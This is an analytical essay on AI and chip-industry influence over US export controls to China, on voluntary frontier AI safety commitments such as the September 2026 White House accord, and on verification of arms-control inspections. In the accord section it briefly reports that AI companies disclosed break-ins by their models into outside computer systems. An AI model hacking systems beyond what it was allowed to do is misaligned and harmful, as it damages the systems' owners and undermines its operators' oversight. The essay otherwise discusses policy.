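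Microsoft wanted looser export rules in February and tighter ones in the autumn, but both positions would have helped it get chips. The Diffusion Rule limited how many it could install in data centres abroad, while the GAIN AI Act would have put it ahead of Chinese buyers. Cloud providers can therefore side with people who worry about China's military without sharing that worry, and they may stop doing so if a bill's terms change.

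In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders opposing new chip bills. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Anthropic as a notable exception among the major AI companies. One of the bills would have required location checks on exported chips. The checks would have burdened the chips' owners as well as their makers, without giving American customers priority in return.

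Lobbying spending doesn't explain Nvidia's win over the GAIN AI Act very well. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Microsoft alone spends about $3 million a quarter on federal lobbying. But Nvidia probably cared about the bill much more than Microsoft did, and Microsoft had a reason not to fight too hard for the bill because it depends on Nvidia for chips.

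White House support probably mattered more than the $5 million. The president had just used chip licences in trade talks, so the administration had its own reason to oppose a bill that would restrict them. House leaders also said the defence bill was the wrong place for the measure. Nvidia's side won, but the administration might have fought the bill anyway.

In Buzard's model, the legislature is friendlier to the industry than the negotiators are. On chip exports, however, the president has been friendlier to Nvidia than Congress has, so Nvidia has mainly tried to get Congress to leave the decisions to him.

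### The approval of the H200

Five days after Huang's visit, on 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if it paid the government 25% of the proceeds, a payment he called a tariff, according to ABC News. The Commerce Department followed in January with a rule that lets officials approve exports of the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. Exporters must meet security and supply conditions, such as showing that American customers can get enough chips. The rule therefore gave Microsoft and Amazon a weaker version of what they had sought through the GAIN AI Act.

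Nvidia had wanted more than the H200. Before Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea that October, he suggested they might discuss Blackwell chips. Afterwards he said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell. The Wall Street Journal reported that senior officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had talked him out of raising Blackwell. The H200 was a compromise between Huang's request and the objections of Trump's cabinet.

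There were other possible motives for allowing H200 sales to China. Sacks had argued for months that selling more chips to China would help the United States lead in technology. Officials reportedly concluded that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, already had systems that could compete with the H200, which would reduce the risk of selling it. The 25% payment also appealed to Trump, who likes tariffs. He probably also wanted to keep the truce with Beijing, since he said in his announcement that he had told Xi and that Xi had responded positively.

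Even so, the H200 decision is stronger evidence of Nvidia's influence than the repeal of the Diffusion Rule. Few other American companies were asking for it, several cabinet members were wary of such sales, and the request came from one executive, Huang, who had unusual access to Trump. These facts make a purely strategic explanation less convincing, particularly as nobody has named a Chinese concession that Trump received in exchange, but they don't prove that he would have refused without Huang.

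Pressure to use the new policy then came from inside the government. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pushed his staff to speed up approvals.

### Whether selling chips helps or hurts Huawei

Nvidia argues for selling to China on the grounds that Chinese companies denied American chips will buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better products and eventually compete with Nvidia everywhere. It also makes the related argument that dependence on American chips is an advantage for the United States. Developers who learn to write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and a country that relies on American suppliers has something to lose in a dispute. Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the United States benefits when "the world’s AI infrastructure is built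 on American technology" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

Critics reply that Huawei is short of factories, not customers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Chinese companies want 300,000 advanced chips a year and that Chinese factories can make only 100,000. If Nvidia sells them another 150,000, Huawei and its Chinese rivals still sell everything they make, and China has 250,000 chips instead of 100,000. Nvidia's sales would start to displace Chinese ones only if the total exceeded 300,000. The argument that Nvidia's lost sales fund Huawei therefore becomes stronger as Chinese production grows.

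Analysts who favour controls thought in late 2025 that this point was far off. Chris McGuire, a former official at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that Huawei's output in 2026 would provide only a few per cent of Nvidia's total computing power. A shortage could still help Huawei in the long run, because prices rise and investors can be confident that a new factory will have buyers. This is the best version of Nvidia's argument, and an estimate of one year's output can't refute it.

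The argument about dependence has a different weakness, because China's dependence is useful to Washington only if Washington might one day cut off the supply, and Beijing knows this. China's government has therefore limited purchases of the chips that Washington approved. It was promoting domestic chips well before 2022, so the American controls did not create that policy, though they probably strengthened support for it.

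Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He argues that computing power is the main thing Chinese developers lack and that a model trained with it could have military uses. In July 2025, a group of former security officials and analysts made a similar case against H20 sales, warning that chips for running models would also help China's armed forces. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the restrictions, since it competes with Chinese developers and needs chips that might otherwise go to them. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, as a seller of the chips, but the former security officials were neither buying nor selling them.

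Members of both parties in Congress have criticized the sales. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said at the December hearing, "Profit will never come before patriotism" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising profits at the expense of national security, with the government's permission.

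### Few chips sold, and a stronger reaction in Congress

The approval had little effect at first. By 24 February 2026, more than two months after Trump's announcement, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to an official quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any chips. In July Kessler said that "very few" had gone to China.

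The Chinese government also limited sales of Nvidia's chips in China. Chinese customs officials reportedly told shippers in January 2026 that the H200 could not enter the country. China permitted the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, under import licences granted case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. The H20 had met similar resistance in 2025, when Chinese regulators questioned its security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales in the three months to October 2025 were only about $50 million.

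American officials approved far more chips for export than China took. Between December 2025 and May 2026, they authorised exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had applied to ship, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, though both companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged military links.

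Nvidia's sales of these older chips to China rose to $2.4 billion in the three months to late October 2026, or about 2% of its data-centre revenue. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping them by mid-November. The company had lobbied for a year and a half to get permission for these sales, though it could easily have done without them.

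The approval also provoked Congress. On 19 December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would treat chip exports somewhat like arms sales. Congress would have 30 days to review any proposal to sell an adversary a chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Sacks opposed the bill, but in January the committee approved it by 42 votes to 2. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that by July Banks had secured its inclusion in the Senate's next defence bill.

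Nvidia again opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act. A former congressional aide who had dealt with the company called it the bill's biggest opponent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). A supporter of the bill said in the same report that the White House was the main hurdle.

A scandal then weakened Nvidia's position. In November Huang confirmed an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. She is suspected of having ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang told senators that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. He resigned as chief executive but had returned by the end of the month. During his absence Trump telephoned him twice, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return, according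 to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

These calls show Huang's standing with the administration unusually clearly, but they did not protect Nvidia in Congress. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott endorsed a group of chip bills for the defence package on 3 December. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The current version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. According to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), Huang conceded at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

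Huang also said in his written statement that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first. This was the principle behind the GAIN AI Act, which he had gone to Washington to oppose exactly a year earlier. When Banks asked him about the change, Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks had in mind.

### Chips in the talks between Trump and Xi

Chips have featured in trade talks between the United States and China since at least the summer of 2025, and the two countries' leaders discussed them in South Korea that October. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had delayed adding the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, partly to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining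 chip". The government had its own diplomatic reason for the delay, so Nvidia would not have needed to ask for it.

Less is documented about the Washington summit in September 2026. Before the talks, Warren said that Huang should be "nowhere near the negotiating table", and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, accused Trump of having already negotiated controls away. The White House replied that it had the strictest export controls in modern history. The two presidents launched a dialogue on AI but left their competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) explains that they also extended their trade truce by two months, which postponed the questions of rare earths and technology restrictions. Chips and export controls were still in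 dispute when the leaders met in Shenzhen in November.

There is no published account of China promising anything about AI in return for the H20 or the H200. This matters because one concession can often secure more than one thing in return. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that access to American chips is worth 10 to Beijing, and that it would lose 3 by releasing rare earths and 6 by accepting checks on its largest AI projects. Beijing would agree to both in exchange for the chips, since 3 + 6 is less than 10. If Washington offers the chips for the rare earths alone, it gets the trade deal easily, but it then has to find something else worth at least 6 to Beijing to get the checks.

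| What Washington asks for in return for chips worth 10 | Cost to Beijing | What Washington still needs for AI checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | 3 | Another concession worth at least 6 |
| Rare earths and AI checks | 9 | Nothing |

Looser controls may therefore make a trade deal easier to reach but use up a concession that Washington needs for an AI agreement. Washington can withdraw export licences and offer them again, so the loss need not be permanent. But it can't take back chips that have already arrived, and each reversal makes its next promise less believable.

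There is a case for giving China access to American chips early. If Chinese chips improve enough, that access will no longer be sufficient by itself to get Beijing to accept AI checks. China's limits on H200 imports suggest that Beijing already values that chip less than American officials assumed. A stable trade relationship might also be necessary before the two sides can discuss AI at all. The new dialogue began while H200 exports were legal, but talks require little of either government, and no published evidence connects the dialogue to the exports.

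The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop a president from trading away Blackwell chips in a deal over soybeans, but for at least 18 months it would also stop him from offering them for a serious agreement on AI. He could offer other advanced chips only if Congress did not object. In Putnam's terms, these limits would shrink the American win-set. They could also help American negotiators ask for more, since the negotiators could truthfully tell China that Congress would not accept a deal that gave the United States too little.

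Nvidia wants permission to sell chips to China, while Anthropic wants the government to keep them out of the country. Neither company is pressing for the policy that would be most useful in AI talks, which is to keep the controls in place and offer to relax them in return for commitments that each side could check.

### ASML and the Dutch government

A government may also want to restrict technology that is under another government's control. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Netherlands stopped ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China in 2019, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for some older ones. ASML warned, much as Nvidia does, that the controls would push China to develop its own equipment.

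ASML has great structural power at home. In 2024, after it hinted that it might expand elsewhere, the Dutch government announced €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training in the Eindhoven region, where ASML is based. But the company still could not sell freely to China. Its machines contain American parts, so Washington could threaten to impose its own restrictions if the Dutch refused to restrict exports. Nvidia is American, so it mainly has to persuade its own government, which writes the rules.

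The Dutch government has recently taken ASML's side more openly. Roll Call reports that it objected on the company's behalf to the MATCH Act, another bill in the American defence package. The bill would press allies to adopt matching controls on chipmaking equipment and apply American ones if they did not. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's expected revenue this year, a much larger share than Nvidia earns there. Faisal reports that negotiators later softened the bill, replacing an outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. The change came after the Dutch objection, but American industry groups had also opposed the bill, in a letter that also warned it would harm diplomacy.

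## Voluntary commitments and what they do to binding proposals

A government that cannot pass an AI law, or doesn't want one, can ask companies for a public promise instead. Developers have made several of these voluntary commitments since 2023, and no law enforces them. They can become a template that governments use in later agreements abroad or write into law, or they can remove the pressure to pass a law at all.

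### How a promise can help or block a law

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law on safety testing would be worth 10 to the public, and that its supporters would have to spend 4 in money and effort to get it passed. If companies promise measures worth 7 and keep their word, the law would add only 3, so nobody has a reason to spend 4 on it and the promise replaces the law. The public may not mind, since it gets 7 without spending anything, whereas the law would have left it with 6 after the 4 spent on passing it.

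Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built a model of this kind and tested part of it on American pollution data. They found that a greater threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, led companies to release fewer toxic chemicals. We would therefore expect companies to promise most when a law looks likely.

The result changes if companies do only half of what they promised. The law would then add 6.5, which is well worth 4, but its supporters won't try to pass it unless they know about the shortfall.

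A promise can also make a law easier to accept. If complying with a law would cost a developer 6, and it has already spent 5 of that keeping its promise, the law adds only 1 and the developer has little reason to fight it. Its government can then offer the same duties to other countries without much fear of opposition at home, because the promise has enlarged what Putnam calls the win-set, the range of agreements that could win domestic approval.

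### From the White House to Seoul and New Delhi

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the Biden White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. By their terms, the promises would last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House said that it had consulted 20 other governments and that the promises would support Japan's work on AI in the G7.

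That work produced the Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023, which has 11 points and contains all eight of the American promises in some form. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four joined later. The Seoul text lists the same eight promises as good practice, mostly in the White House's words, and adds a new promise that each company would publish a safety framework setting out which risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

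| Duty | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but test them in more languages and cultures |
| Protect unreleased models from theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share information about risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but share statistics on how people use AI |
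| Help people recognise AI-generated content | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Research bias and privacy | Yes | Yes | Only "societal risks" in general | No |
| Protect personal data and copyright in training | No | Yes | No | No |
| Set risk limits, and stop if they can't be met | No | No | Yes | No |

The near-identical wording is good evidence that the Seoul text copied the American one. But the companies had already accepted the duties the two texts share. The G7 governments' Hiroshima code calls for copyright safeguards, while the Seoul text, which companies signed, doesn't mention them.

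The New Delhi commitments addressed different subjects instead of building on the earlier texts. This probably had more to do with India's priorities as host than with company pressure, because India cared more about jobs and about models that work badly in Indian languages. The commitments left the Seoul promises in place but added nothing for companies to do about dangerous models.

### Which promises became law

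In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the government about their safety tests and their protections against model theft. Three months earlier, the companies had promised to test their models and protect them from theft. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The safety frameworks promised in Seoul have lasted better, and they are the best evidence for the template effect. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish one. The EU's code, a voluntary text with legal effect, requires signatories that train the most capable models to write one and follow it. Anthropic had published such a policy in September 2023, so the idea went from one company to an international summit and then to a state's law in about two years.

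Companies have cited the American voluntary commitments both for and against binding rules. The associations that opposed a binding treaty in January 2024 cited them as a reason to wait. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* described the White House commitments as building blocks of an existing US framework. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI also proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

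### Whether companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on a detailed list of actions drawn from the eight promises. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

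The study counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero. This matters most for protection against theft, because describing the defences in detail could help a thief. The promises also formally covered only models more powerful than those available in mid-2023, which some of the later signatories may never have built. The scores measure what outsiders can confirm, and actual compliance could be higher.

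Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a safety framework by the end of 2025, though the deadline was the Paris summit that February. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. Almost no company gave a number for the risk it would tolerate, or named the model abilities that would make it pause development. A company that combined the best practices of the 12 would have scored 52%.

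| Company | SaferAI's score, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| Meta | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| xAI | 18% |

SaferAI, the non-profit behind these scores, advocates stricter risk management and chose a demanding standard that the companies never agreed to meet. It also graded documents rather than conduct, and a company can ignore a thorough framework or follow good practices that it hasn't written down.

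There is less evidence on how companies behave. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published safety information about it only weeks later. That August, 60 British legislators accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google denied. Anthropic's policy had included a promise to stop training more capable models unless the company could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone made little sense while competitors carried on.

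Anthropic's reason is an argument for binding rules, since a rule that applies to every developer removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. It is also a warning to foreign governments that a company can rewrite any promise their negotiators accept in place of a treaty.

### A voluntary scheme backed by export controls

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

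On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company couldn't restore until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice, whatever the order says.

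Companies did not dictate this policy. Anthropic lost the use of its best products for almost three weeks, and the government needed no new law or vote. Anthropic may have been an easy target because of its poor relations with the White House, and this doesn't prove the government would have treated Google the same way. But OpenAI had better relations and still complied with a request, presumably with Anthropic's experience in mind.

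On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to settle how the government would handle new models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration did not publish the resulting rules, which annoyed smaller developers. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about them, according to The Information.

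The June episode has mixed implications for diplomacy. A president who can stop a model's release with an export order could make American developers respect an international agreement they dislike. However, other governments can't copy rules they aren't allowed to read, or check whether Washington applies them evenly.

### The White House accord of September 2026

By September, AI companies had disclosed a series of break-ins by their models into outside computer systems, and some executives were calling for slower development. On 29 September, Trump and six company leaders signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 promises, did not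 sign this one.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text. Each company is to take four steps:

1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models don't hack into systems.
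2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the controls too.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The third step is weaker than it may sound, because the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer could pass with weak controls if they worked as designed. The reports then go to the company's own directors.

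Compared with the 2023 promises, the accord adds board-level responsibility and an outside check on the company's safety work. Its four steps leave out public reporting on what models can do, labels for AI-generated content, research on bias, and the Seoul promise to stop if a company can't control the risks.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to enforce it under American consumer law, which lets the commission act against companies that deceive customers with false promises. However, Duball noticed that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

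Reactions differed over how much the accord would change. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to, or had already promised to. It quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only legal liability and regulation can reduce the risks. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but acknowledges unanswered questions.

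The accord leaves room for a law, since it says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start" and that Amodei took the same view. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the job as done. The wording on codifying is consistent with both views because it commits nobody to a date or to supporting a bill.

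### The Senate bill that failed on the same day

A few hours before the White House released the accord, Democratic Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The details in this table come from Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) and the text of the accord.

| | The accord's four steps | Warner's bill |
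|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | The companies | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Government access before release | None | At least 45 days |
| Reports of incidents | To the company's board | To the government within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security is at imminent risk |
| Legal force | None | Enforceable standards |

Warner tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. He said that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that independent judges should have a role, and that a federal law must also deal with the growing number of state laws. He was working on his own bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. Because one objection was enough to block Warner's bill, its failure doesn't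 show how many senators would have voted for it.

The dates suggest that the accord's promises did not replace a law, because Congress had failed to agree on one before it saw the accord. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft from Senate negotiators on 14 September that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state laws. Two days later, the chance of passing anything before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. On the morning of the signing, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks between the parties had stalled.

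The accord gave opponents of a law something to cite. After the White House lunch, House Speaker Mike Johnson pushed back on calls for regulation. He praised the companies' "statement of principles", with its internal and external reviews, and promised only that Congress would keep deliberating. His argument is an example of the substitute effect, although he might well have opposed a law anyway.

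Not every company asked for a substitute for regulation. Two weeks earlier, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had described industry leaders warning of harm while Trump and Congress held back. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would never stifle the technology's growth. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The administration wanted a voluntary text at least as much as the companies did.

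Trump also rejected doing much with China on AI safety, days after agreeing to a channel for reporting incidents. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked, arguing that the United States was ahead. The accord let him respond to public worries without conceding anything to other countries. If the accord reassures voters, he has less reason to seek an international agreement.

### What the companies have done since the accord

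On 4 October Trump named a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for its four goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company must set up its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that missing the date carries no penalty. The companies also set January dates for safety control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to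 ‘monitor model safety’*. The minimum standards are due on 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from Sputnik International, a Russian state outlet that cites the White House.

The six companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they finish the standards that the auditors are supposed to apply. Hiring early gives the auditors time to learn how each company works. But until the standards are finished, nobody can judge whether the audits will be demanding, and the companies will be audited against standards they wrote themselves.

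California may supply part of what the accord lacks. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September, one on certifying independent AI evaluators and one on registering AI auditors. The accord's four steps don't require companies to choose auditors from the state's register, but if companies did so, a voluntary promise would start to rest on public rules.

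Warner has said he will keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). By early December Congress had not passed it or any other law requiring developers to submit models for review. At the federal level, voluntary commitments have so far taken the place of a law more often than they have led to one, mainly because Congress left a gap for them to fill.

### Promises to other governments

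The template effect is easier to find outside Washington. Nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces it in full. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia did not sign, and neither did the American or Chinese government.

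The declaration cites the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork and goes beyond both in places. Its signatories agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. Developers promise to build ways of shutting a model down, even during training and internal use, and all signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That last promise helps governments that want to legislate, because a company that has signed it can't easily object to national standards in principle.

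Other parts are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with what they already do. The signatories commit only to exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help, not to creating one.

Britain has collected promises from AI companies without legislating. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies signing the ten Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the principles after King Charles invited those involved to a meeting in Scotland. Two days after the report, the business secretary rejected a legal duty to test models. He didn't give the principles as his reason, so the timing is weak evidence that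 they replaced a law.

Voluntary commitments have gained the backing of law mostly where a legislature was willing to act. The EU had a binding law behind its voluntary code, and California made a voluntary commitment a legal requirement. Britain, Canada and Japan have followed earlier commitments with further declarations, which may help the three countries agree with one another but leave each company free to abandon its commitments.

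A company that wants to keep a promise to a foreign government may need permission from its own. OpenAI and Anthropic found this in September 2026, when the White House asked them to withhold new models from Britain's testing institute. Two months later, both companies signed the Paris text on sharing information and supporting independent evaluation. The American government did not sign it and could make the same request again.

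## Companies as the party to be inspected

A treaty limiting AI development would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Inspectors would have to do much of this checking in data centres that companies own and on chips that companies designed.

Companies whose sites would be inspected have a say in what a government can sign. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a "golden rule" of arms control: a treaty's rights and duties apply equally to every member. Under that rule, the United States has to admit inspectors to American data centres if it wants them in Chinese ones. If American owners persuade their government to refuse a type of inspection at home, it can't demand that type in China.

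Chipmakers influence AI agreements because they decide what a chip can report about itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations and that one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips would reach the limit in about 116 days. An inspector who counts the chips learns that the owner could break the limit in about four months, but not whether the chips spent that time training a model or answering customers' questions. To find out, she needs the owner's records, access to the software, or chips that keep a trustworthy log of their own work. Chipmakers would have to build the log, and a new chip takes years to design. Until such chips exist, governments may have to limit the number of chips instead, because inspectors can count them.

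Governments have negotiated over inspections of private plants before. American companies helped one treaty through the Senate and opposed a central part of another.

### Chemical companies and the vote of 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Many ordinary chemical companies handle substances that could be used to make such weapons. The treaty makes them declare these substances and opens some of their plants to international inspectors. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, advice to clients from the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro, warned that the rules covered anyone who produced, stored or sold such chemicals. Supporters expected the treaty to affect about 2,000 American companies.

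The American chemical industry once lobbied against an earlier ban on using chemical weapons, but by the 1980s it was helping to write the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). According to *Industry, business support CWC*, a pro-treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists' website, companies worked on the rules for inspections and trade secrets under Presidents Reagan and Bush. Their trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, also tested the treaty in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants.

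A trial inspection can show what inspectors need to see and which secrets that would expose, so companies can ask for specific protections instead of opposing inspections altogether. The final treaty allows "managed access" when inspectors investigate a suspected violation. For example, the host may cover sensitive equipment or let inspectors test a sample only for the presence of listed chemicals.

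The treaty also penalises countries that stay outside it. Members may not trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-members, and after three years the ban extended to a second list that includes ingredients with industrial uses. In a letter quoted in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, the association's president, Fred Webber, told the Senate that the industry exported $60 billion of goods and could lose "hundreds of millions" in foreign sales if the United States did not act. That is roughly 1% of exports, but it gave companies a specific loss to cite and raised what Putnam calls their cost of no agreement.

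The penalty can't explain why the industry first backed the treaty, because that support began before negotiators finished the text in 1992. FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* dates the association's support to more than a decade before the vote. Companies probably also wanted to repair their reputation after the scandal over Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam.

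Opponents of the treaty claimed to be defending business. At an April 1997 hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the committee's leadership called the treaty "dangerously flawed" and warned of unconstitutional inspections and industrial espionage. Chemical companies were well placed to answer these objections because they expected to be inspected. According to FAS, a chemical industry executive said senators acted surprised whenever he came to argue for the treaty. The industry's support was more informative because it surprised them, which fits Milner's account of endorsements.

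The Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty by 74 votes to 26 (Process Engineering, *Chemical weapons ban in force*), seven more than it needed. Companies were only partly responsible for this result, because President Clinton had also promised the Republican leader in writing that he would withdraw from the treaty if it harmed American security.

After approval, Congress restricted inspections with a 1998 law that let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and kept samples from leaving the country. The government didn't issue reporting rules for companies until the end of 1999. Meanwhile, European countries took close to 60% of the industry inspections in 1998, and their governments complained, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

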